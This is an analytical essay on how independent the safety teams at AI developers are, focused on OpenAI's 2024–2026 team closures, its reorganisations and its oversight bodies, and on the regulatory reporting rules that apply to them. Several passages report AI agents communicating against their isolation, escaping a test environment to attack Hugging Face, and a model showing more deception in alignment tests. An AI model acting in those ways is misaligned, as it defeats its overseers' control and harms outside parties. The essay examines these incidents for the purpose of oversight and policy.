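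The hull that Lochridge criticised later cracked and OceanGate replaced it with another of similar design, so the link between his dismissal and the implosion is indirect. But a regulator who had asked in 2018 why the company dismissed its director of marine operations could have read his inspection report. The agency that received his complaint dealt with retaliation, and the one with expertise in vessels did not follow it up. A reporting rule therefore has to send news of a dismissal to someone who can judge the safety issue behind it.

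### Resignations, poor performance and protected people whom nobody heeds

Most departures are not dismissals, and many have private causes. Suppose a regulator oversees 50 companies whose heads of safety stay for five years on average. About ten will leave each year even if no safety function is eroding. A regulator who treated every departure as a warning would be wrong most of the time, but ten private conversations a year would take little time. Two departures from the same post within two years are more informative, although about three of the 50 companies would see this by chance in any two-year period. The same caution applies when safety leaders leave AI developers.

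The Basel rule on removal is easy to avoid, because a chief executive can offer a risk officer a generous settlement to resign. Britain's rules are better in this respect, because a bank must notify its regulators when a chief risk officer stops doing the job, whether the officer resigned, retired or was dismissed. The regulator can then question the officer directly, which helps because people who leave under a settlement may be reluctant to speak first. In American aviation, a company may not prohibit unit members from contacting the FAA, so a member can explain her concerns to the agency before she decides to leave.

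Protection could also keep incompetent people in important posts, though none of these rules forbids a company to replace them. A risk officer who suited Silicon Valley Bank in 2019, for example, might not have suited it in 2021, when it was roughly three times as large. The European directive only moves the decision to remove a risk officer from the chief executive to the non-executive directors, who have less to gain from a compliant successor. In aviation, the FAA must set minimum qualifications for unit members and may withdraw its approval of any member "at any time and for any reason". The member is entitled to notice and can appeal within the agency, but not to a court.

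The FAA can use that power to remove poor performers, but it could also use it to remove members for being strict. The panel heard that FAA managers had sometimes agreed with Boeing to overrule unit members, and the FAA can end a member's role without having to convince a judge. Removing a member for being strict would be harder if the FAA had to give written reasons for each withdrawal and someone outside its Boeing office reviewed them.

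People in safety roles can still be ignored even when their posts are secure, and rules about appointment and dismissal do almost nothing to prevent this. The European directive lets a bank's risk staff warn the board directly, but the board doesn't have to act on the warning. Unit members at Boeing have a stronger position because an aircraft needs their approval, so managers have to persuade, pressure or bypass them. ONR's suggested letters of concern fall between these two arrangements, since managers remain free to disagree but must give their reasons in writing.

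Long vacancies are easier to interpret than departures because a company may have no control over why someone left, but it does control how hard it looks for a successor, who covers the work in the meantime and whether that person also reports to the managers they are reviewing. ONR already suggests putting long-standing vacancies through the procedure for organisational change. Using that procedure when the head of safety post is vacant would make the company assess the risk before the post is filled.

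## Separate or built in: reorganised safety teams at AI developers

A company may move its safety specialists into its product teams so that managers hear from them sooner, or so that managers can overrule them more easily. The organisation chart doesn't show which reason applies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has dissolved three teams with safety roles since 2024, and in July 2026 it placed its remaining safety teams under a research executive. Outsiders know more about these changes than about those at other frontier AI developers, but mostly from leaked memos, press statements and people who had just resigned. These sources provide much less information than the inspection reports on nuclear plants.

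### Three teams that OpenAI dissolved

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's reasons for leaving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

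Kahn reported later that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received the promised computing power. If so, it was weak from the start rather than eroded. The promise also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total could shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 two years later, the team's 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 5% without OpenAI breaking its promise.

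Some of OpenAI's safety researchers were leaving at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said about 16 remained by August. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, and said they were "individually giving up". His estimate suggests that OpenAI lost nearly half of an experienced group, but it comes from one former employee and does not count new recruits.

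The second team, AGI Readiness, advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for such systems. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying he wanted to work more independently, and OpenAI reassigned the team's members. OpenAI created the third team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote the company's mission among staff and the public. It disbanded the team in February 2026, described this as routine reorganisation, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

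Superalignment did research, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment explained the company's purpose. None of these teams was an independent safety function. Losing them may have made OpenAI's decisions worse, but it did not remove anyone whose job was to question a particular release and insist on an answer.

### The reorganisations of July and August 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team had a more direct part in release decisions, because it tested whether models could help cause catastrophes. OpenAI gave the team its formal role in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described the team's work as "identifying, forecasting and quantifying" dangerous capabilities, and listed the team separately from its safety researchers and the staff who monitor how people use its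 products. That description is a rough public baseline, but it lacks the number of staff and the reporting line, which an inspector would want first.

The team's leadership had already changed several times. Its first head moved to other work in July 2024. OpenAI was advertising the post in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the new head would lead the technical strategy for assessing severe risks. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman planned to work with him on changes across the company.

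In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a report in Wired, quotes Chen as saying that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Chen also said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

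These facts are undisputed, but their significance depends partly on the earlier structure, which outsiders know less well. Stan (2026) observes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years. If Heidecke already reported to the head of research, the July change added a layer of management but did not end the safety teams' independence, which they had already lost or never had.

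In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

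The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and that OpenAI did not dispute this. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree on whether the people doing this work still form a team.

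The answer matters if it affects who combines their findings. OpenAI recognises in its own rules that risks can interact. A model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each judge their own part acceptable and miss the combined risk. Jain may bring the assessments together, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. OpenAI did not mention a head of preparedness in its denial, so outsiders could not tell whether Scandinaro still had that role.

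### Resignations and dismissals

Heidecke was one of several leaders to leave that summer. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* (Tom's Guide) reported that Achiam had also left, and that Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, had left after less than a year. A Gizmodo timeline traces departures from safety leadership back to Leike's in 2024.

Two successive heads of safety systems left within two years, one in November 2024 and the other in July 2026. If people stayed in such posts for two years on average, about 26% of companies would lose at least two heads by chance in any two-year period. Turnover at this rate deserves investigation, but it is weak evidence of erosion in an industry where people change jobs often.

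On 3 October 2026 David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because OpenAI's culture was "broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped to draft the rules for assessing catastrophic risk. He objected to the practice of releasing systems, finding their faults and then strengthening the safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that this "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against individual mistakes.

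OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports both sides and says Robinson acknowledged using a public relations firm. His testimony is valuable because he saw the evidence behind 12 launches, but he mainly criticised the company's culture rather than a loss of independent oversight.

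OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and said they had received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to understand and control, and pressed for more cooperation with outside safety groups.

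Outsiders cannot settle that dispute because the details of the alleged misconduct are confidential, but the effect on other staff does not depend entirely on who is right. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said the company's communications had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Interviews with those colleagues could test this claim, as interviews did at the Watts Bar nuclear plant. Until then, the claim is plausible but untested, and it comes from people with a grievance.

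### The Safety Advisory Group

Inside OpenAI, the body that comes closest to formal challenge is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. It is separate from the Preparedness team, which supplied much of its evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a release goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities and send the group a report.
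2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A "High" capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability would create a new kind of threat.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff send a second report on the safeguards.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards.
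5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. The board can reverse it.

The group can therefore question a release but cannot prevent one. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster", so the company's leaders can decide without waiting for it. The decision-making rules do not require them to answer the group in writing when they reject its advice, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying major models. By contrast, a British oversight team that issues a formal letter of concern should get a reasoned reply whatever the managers decide.

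The company's leaders also appoint the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and the leaders may reappoint them. If a member opposed a popular release, the leaders could let that member's term expire and would not have to explain a dismissal. European banks have a stronger rule, under which the non-executive directors must approve the removal of a head of risk.

These are weaknesses rather than signs of erosion, because the group has been advisory since OpenAI created it in 2023. One change to the written rules does look like erosion. In the 2023 version, OpenAI said the board would receive the relevant documents without having to ask. The 2025 version gives a committee of the board "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. Directors may still see the same papers, but the later wording relies more on them knowing what to ask for.

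The group appears to have survived the reorganisations of 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates them, lists the group, the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to its rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave the group a role, but worded it loosely, stating that the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment that the rules cover.

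The new phrase could mean that the group's role has been reduced, or it could be an imprecise summary. The November document covers decisions at every stage from early training onwards, so the group might review only some of those decisions and still examine every release. A list of the year's releases with the date of each review would show whether it does, but OpenAI does not publish one.

In August, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself. That same month, the company judged that a model called Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that rewrites a rule just as the rule begins to apply could easily weaken it, which is why British nuclear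 companies need the regulator's approval to alter their approved change procedures. In OpenAI's favour, it had announced in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it described the revision as a tightening. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

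Other developers have also moved safety staff closer to the people who build models, but they have published less about it. The table lists the main safety role or body each company has described and the clearest changes up to early 2026.

| Developer | Who holds the safety role | Position in the company | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan from October 2024 | Kaplan was also chief science officer. Under the 2024 policy, the officer approved training and release decisions and reported serious breaches to the board | Dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 |
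| Google DeepMind | An AGI safety council led by Shane Legg, and a responsibility and safety council | Legg is a co-founder and chief AGI scientist. The chief operating officer co-chaired the second council | Google moved its responsible AI teams into the laboratory in April 2024 |
| Meta | Senior leaders, after specialists have reviewed the risks | Part of management | Split up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and cut staff who reviewed product risks in 2025 |
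| xAI | "Risk owners" responsible for particular risks | Part of management | Several members of a small safety team left around the start of 2026, shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX |

None of these arrangements clearly separates the challenger from the people delivering the models. Anthropic's officer had the most formal authority, because he approved decisions instead of just advising on them. But as chief science officer he had a stake in the research he was approving, so he would not count as independent by ONR's standard.

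Meta's 2025 cuts come closest to a measurable loss of resources. The company said automated checks would take over some of the reviews, so the size of the loss depends on how well those checks work. Many of the reviews concerned privacy and legal compliance, which have little to do with catastrophic risks from AI. At xAI, departures from a small team could remove much of its capacity, but outsiders cannot tell how much without recruitment figures.

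Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, also resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that he did not give a specific reason, so it is hard to tell from his departure whether the team had lost anything.

The change to Anthropic's pause commitments that month is a harder case. The earlier policy required Anthropic to pause work on a more capable model if the necessary safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors were doing. Kaplan argued that pausing would not make anyone safer if competitors carried on. The new policy added public risk reports and kept some commitments to delay, though these commitments depend partly on the state of the competition.

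This policy change did not take staff, funds or access to the board from any safety team, and a company may weaken a safety rule without making its challengers less independent. However, a fixed rule can also give a challenger authority. If the responsible scaling officer found a safeguard incomplete under the old policy, the officer could point to the rule, and the chief executive would have to break a public promise to continue. Under the new policy, the officer may have to argue that the danger outweighs the disadvantage of falling behind. The change would amount to erosion if objections that used to stop work no longer did. Readers of the published policy cannot tell whether this has happened, though Anthropic's internal records might show it.

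### The case for integration

OpenAI has a serious argument for placing safety teams under research leaders. It rests on three premises: safety staff who join a project early can influence its design, separate teams find out about projects late or get bypassed, and staff who work alongside developers can still judge a model honestly. If all three are true, integration should make models safer.

The first premise is the strongest. If a model takes 20 weeks to train, a reviewer who sees the plan in the first week can have a dangerous set of training data removed in an afternoon. If she first sees the model in week 21, the same correction may mean repeating months of work, and managers will probably ask her to accept a filter on the finished product instead. Shorter release cycles make late objections even more disruptive, as Chen implied in the memo.

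Early involvement does not guarantee influence, though. NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about the damage to Columbia but had no analysis of their own. A safety researcher who attends every planning meeting at an AI company will have the same problem if she cannot get computing power for her own tests.

Good evidence also supports the second premise. Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. But managers can bypass an integrated team too. Superalignment was part of OpenAI's research organisation, yet it reportedly did not get the computing power it asked for. A rule that no model may advance without the safety team's agreement would address bypassing more directly than a new reporting line would, and it would work whether the team is separate or embedded.

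The third premise, that embedded staff keep their judgement, is the weakest. Boeing's managers could still affect the pay of employees who act for the FAA, and the trusted agents in NASA's Independent Technical Authority lacked protection from project budgets and schedules. Both cases suggest that embedded staff can suffer for exercising honest judgement, though neither shows that they usually give in.

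Separation would not remove every conflict of interest at an AI developer, because AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. A safety researcher in a wholly separate team could still lose money by delaying a release. A recent share buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and ETV Bharat reported that a stock market listing could value it at up to $1 trillion.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, offers a way to keep the benefits of early involvement. In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that an organisation's structure shapes its culture. In a decentralised company, each business unit employs its own safety specialists, and they answer to a manager whose success depends on output. In a centralised company, they answer to senior specialists, in a reporting line that leads to an executive directly under the chief executive.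 Hopkins prefers the centralised structure for controlling major hazards.

Safety specialists can work alongside the teams they check and still report centrally. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, BP created a safety and operational risk function. Its specialists worked inside the operating businesses and could intervene in the company's technical work, but they reported through their own chain to an executive under the chief executive, not to the managers they were checking. The first two premises of the case for integration support embedding specialists in this way, but they do not support giving a research executive control over the specialists' pay and promotion.

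Distance can be harmful even when reporting lines are independent. Six years before the explosion at its Longford gas plant, Esso moved its engineers from the plant to Melbourne, and the operators lost easy access to the engineers' expertise. An AI developer that put its safety researchers in a separate building, with no access to models in training, might make a similar mistake.

Hopkins relies mainly on detailed case studies, many of companies that had disasters, so he cannot show how often decentralised companies operate safely. BP also made many other changes after 2010, which makes the effect of the new function hard to isolate. AI developers' research is also less settled than that of oil companies. A central safety department can enforce a well-tested standard for pressure valves, but nobody yet has an equivalent standard for whether a model will deceive its users. Specialists may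 need to work closely with the people building the models to find out what to check. That is a further reason to embed safety advisers, but someone else still needs to examine their conclusions.

### Who remains to challenge

A company can embed safety advisers and still have independent oversight, as long as a separate challenger remains. Glaese's teams can help design a safer model, but this makes them partly responsible for it, so by ONR's standard they should not also provide the independent challenge when the company decides whether the model is safe enough. An executive in charge of both research and safety has a similar conflict, because she is accountable for a model's progress as well as for objections to it.

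The Safety Advisory Group could be that challenger if its members had no part in building the models, could insist on written answers and did not depend on the company's leaders for reappointment. The published rules guarantee none of these conditions. The group also relies on reports from the teams whose work it judges, although it may ask outside experts for a second opinion.

Outside assessors may fill part of the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems. The four get access to some of the internal material that OpenAI's researchers use. Apollo planned to place six people at the company for four months. They would examine, among other things, whether training had encouraged models to work secretly against their developers and whether OpenAI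 would notice.

The terms give the assessors some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of Altman's September pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic had announced a deal to give METR "employee-like access", which excluded sensitive subjects such as the design of its models.

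The assessors do not answer to OpenAI's research managers, so they are more independent than anyone on its staff. But their work is limited to a particular subject and a fixed period. An assessor whose contract ends in March cannot challenge a release in April, and a critical report does not oblige OpenAI to stop a release. Assessors can more easily supply evidence to an internal challenger than replace one.

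### Scoring the July and August changes

Events after the reorganisation suggest that OpenAI's safety leaders could still stop work. In August the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for the work to meet the new requirements. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain said had performed poorly in alignment tests and shown more deception.

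These decisions are the best evidence against the view that integration left safety staff powerless. They were costly, and the reorganisation had promoted the executives who announced or explained them. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, because in July its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A better test of safety leaders' authority would be what happens when one of them objects to a release that everyone else wants and there has been no recent incident.

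The table scores the two changes against the four things that a safety function can lose.

| Possible loss | July: safety teams placed under a research and safety executive | August: preparedness work led by separate specialists | What outsiders cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | No clear loss, since OpenAI later stopped training and cancelled a release | Unclear, because the head of preparedness may have a smaller role or none | Who proposed the stops, and which objections managers overruled |
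| Resources | No reported cut | No reported job losses | Staff, computing power and workload before and after |
| Access to the top | Possible loss, if Heidecke had reported to someone more senior than Glaese | Possible loss, if the team's head previously had a separate route to senior leaders | The old reporting lines, and who meets the board without managers present |
| Information | Probable gain, through earlier sight of models | Possible loss, if nobody combines findings across subjects | Who sees all the test results, and how early |

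The July change probably improved safety advice. It also left the safety teams reporting to someone responsible for delivering research, so they do not meet this definition of an independent safety function. Whether that is erosion depends on whom they reported to before. The August change is more worrying if it removed the only person who considered all the catastrophic risks together. It is nearly harmless if Jain or Scandinaro still does that job and has enough time to do it well.

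OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing the reporting lines and staff numbers from before and after July, naming the person who combines the assessments, and saying how often its leaders have gone against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. None of this would reveal anything about its models.

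## How regulators' methods could apply to AI developers

No American or European law requires an AI developer to ask permission before reorganising its safety teams, or to report a reorganisation as such. Authorities might still learn of one, because recent laws make the largest developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has accepted further conditions from two state attorneys general. How much authorities learn this way depends largely on what each company chose to write down beforehand.

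### What the AI laws make companies report

The European Union's rules go furthest in regulating how a company is organised. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

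Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, a signatory decides who will oversee, manage, monitor and independently check systemic risks, and gives them appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. The Code describes a structure that automatically satisfies the first duty, in which a board committee oversees the risks and the executive who monitors them has no responsibility for research or product development. An executive in charge of both research and safety, as at OpenAI since July 2026, could not fill that monitoring role, but the company could give it to somebody else or comply in another way.

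A signatory describes this division of responsibility in a safety framework, gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, and sends any update within five business days of confirming it. Closing a safety team that the framework names should therefore lead to a report within days of the confirmed update, but a company whose framework assigns the work only to "relevant teams" could close one without updating the framework.

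California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", but the law does not specify what those practices should be or how many people should carry them out. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but a reorganisation does not count as one. They must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. If a company's summaries became less detailed, an official might suspect that it had lost assessors.

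The developer therefore writes most of the rules that California enforces. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, as saying the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Johnston's group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the accusation.

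OpenAI has two such plans, the Preparedness Framework and the shorter Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two and found that only the Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI took that job away from the group, it would break the Preparedness Framework but perhaps not the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the one that exposes it to fines.

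New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. If a team named in the previous year's framework no longer existed, an auditor could ask why, but possibly not until many months after the team had closed.

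### Employees as a source of information

Employees could tell an authority about a change that no published framework mentions. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Closing a safety team does not by itself meet either condition. These staff could report the closure more safely if the published framework had promised to maintain the team.

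An assessor who is moved into ordinary product work in a reorganisation may also lose this protection, because she may no longer count as someone responsible for managing serious risks. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported illegal conduct, but many damaging reorganisations are legal. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect in August 2026, but it similarly does not cover reports of changes that comply with the Act.

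Investigators who demand the names of employees who raised concerns can discourage the people they most need to hear from. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena whose 16 requests include one for the names of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model testing. The list would help the state find good witnesses. However, employees may not report future concerns if they expect their names to end up in a government file. At the Watts Bar nuclear plant, supervisors preferred to take concerns to an inspector general because they trusted that office to keep them anonymous. Alabama could learn nearly as much by asking for the concerns with the names removed, then inviting the employees to come forward.

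### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The closest equivalent to a nuclear licence condition at an AI developer is OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states that supervise its nonprofit's charitable assets. The nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business since the company's early years. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose but can also make profits for investors. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions.

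The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) protects the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors on the nonprofit's board:

- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- A contract must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
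- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may observe all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- The company must supply the staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The company's own directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. On paper, these terms make the committee more independent than the Safety Advisory Group and let it stop a release, which the group cannot do.

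The duties to give notice are narrower. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. It requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain other changes, such as a new owner, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the changes that require 21 days' notice. The agreement does not require OpenAI to report changes in the staff who test its models.

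Delaware's conditions are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Although this sounds broader, corporate governance usually means the powers of boards and shareholders, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the phrase does not cover a team several levels below the board.

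| Rule | Would closing a safety team require a report? | Recipient and timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the company updates its framework | AI Office, within five business days of confirming the update |
| California's SB 53 | Only if it materially changes the framework | The public, within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | The public, from 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, but an auditor might notice | At an annual audit, from 2028 |
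| OpenAI's agreement with California | Only if it changes the board committee's authority | Attorney general, in advance |
| Delaware's conditions | Only if it is a significant change in corporate governance | Attorney general, in advance |

The two agreements protect the committee that receives the evidence but not the people who produce it. OpenAI could halve the staff who test for biological and cyber risks without changing the committee's authority, but the directors would then have less evidence on which to act. Britain's Licence Condition 36 covers both oversight bodies and the staff who produce their evidence. It also lets the regulator halt a change, whereas California's attorney general would have to take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court.

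### The committee's first year

The best public evidence that the committee uses its authority comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. This is a better record than many oversight teams could show, but it rests on the chair's own account, and outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed or why.

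The committee's resources look weaker. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its grants and general operations. If four directors each gave the committee two days a month, they would have 96 days a year in total, or eight days for each of 12 major releases. They would depend heavily on analysis from the company's staff. This weakness would count as erosion only if the committee once had more help.

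Outsiders also do not know how quickly bad news reaches the committee. Warning signs appeared for weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages from 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. If the committee heard nothing until the public did on 21 July, it learned 70 days after the messages began and 24 days after the responders' advice. If someone told it in June, outsiders would still need to know what it did with the information.

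The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. It met that condition on 9 September, about six weeks early, by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring, considers this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The appointment still increased the board's independence, and it was what the attorney general had asked for.

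OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. In September, Not For Private Gain asked it to use the first report to give figures for the committee's staff and funding, explain when the committee learned of incidents, and list the times the committee had delayed a model. If OpenAI published these facts every year, they would be usable indicators of the committee's resources, information and authority.

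### The investigations and California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and then issued a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice then served its own investigative subpoena, a year after accepting OpenAI's restructuring. The hack prompted Delaware's inquiry too, and nothing public so far suggests that the state is basing it on a change to OpenAI's safety teams.

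On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI's company and its nonprofit for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

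California's complaint against OpenAI opens by blaming an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety and alleging that the company broke its own policies. Its opening argument does not cite the closure of any team, a change of reporting line or a loss of staff. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* describes the same grounds. The state is therefore making a claim about culture, which is hard to prove, without the organisational records that might support or undermine it.

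The best-known reorganisation, the reported end of OpenAI's Preparedness team, would be poor evidence about what caused the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Report Card* places it just before the attack, but the Financial Times dated it to the end of July, after the attack, and OpenAI denies disbanding the team. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the correct order. The change could affect OpenAI's response to the attack or the risk of another, but it cannot have caused this one. To find out whether earlier erosion of oversight contributed, an investigator would need to know who reviewed the test environment in May, whether anyone objected, and who could have stopped the evaluations from resuming on 7 July.

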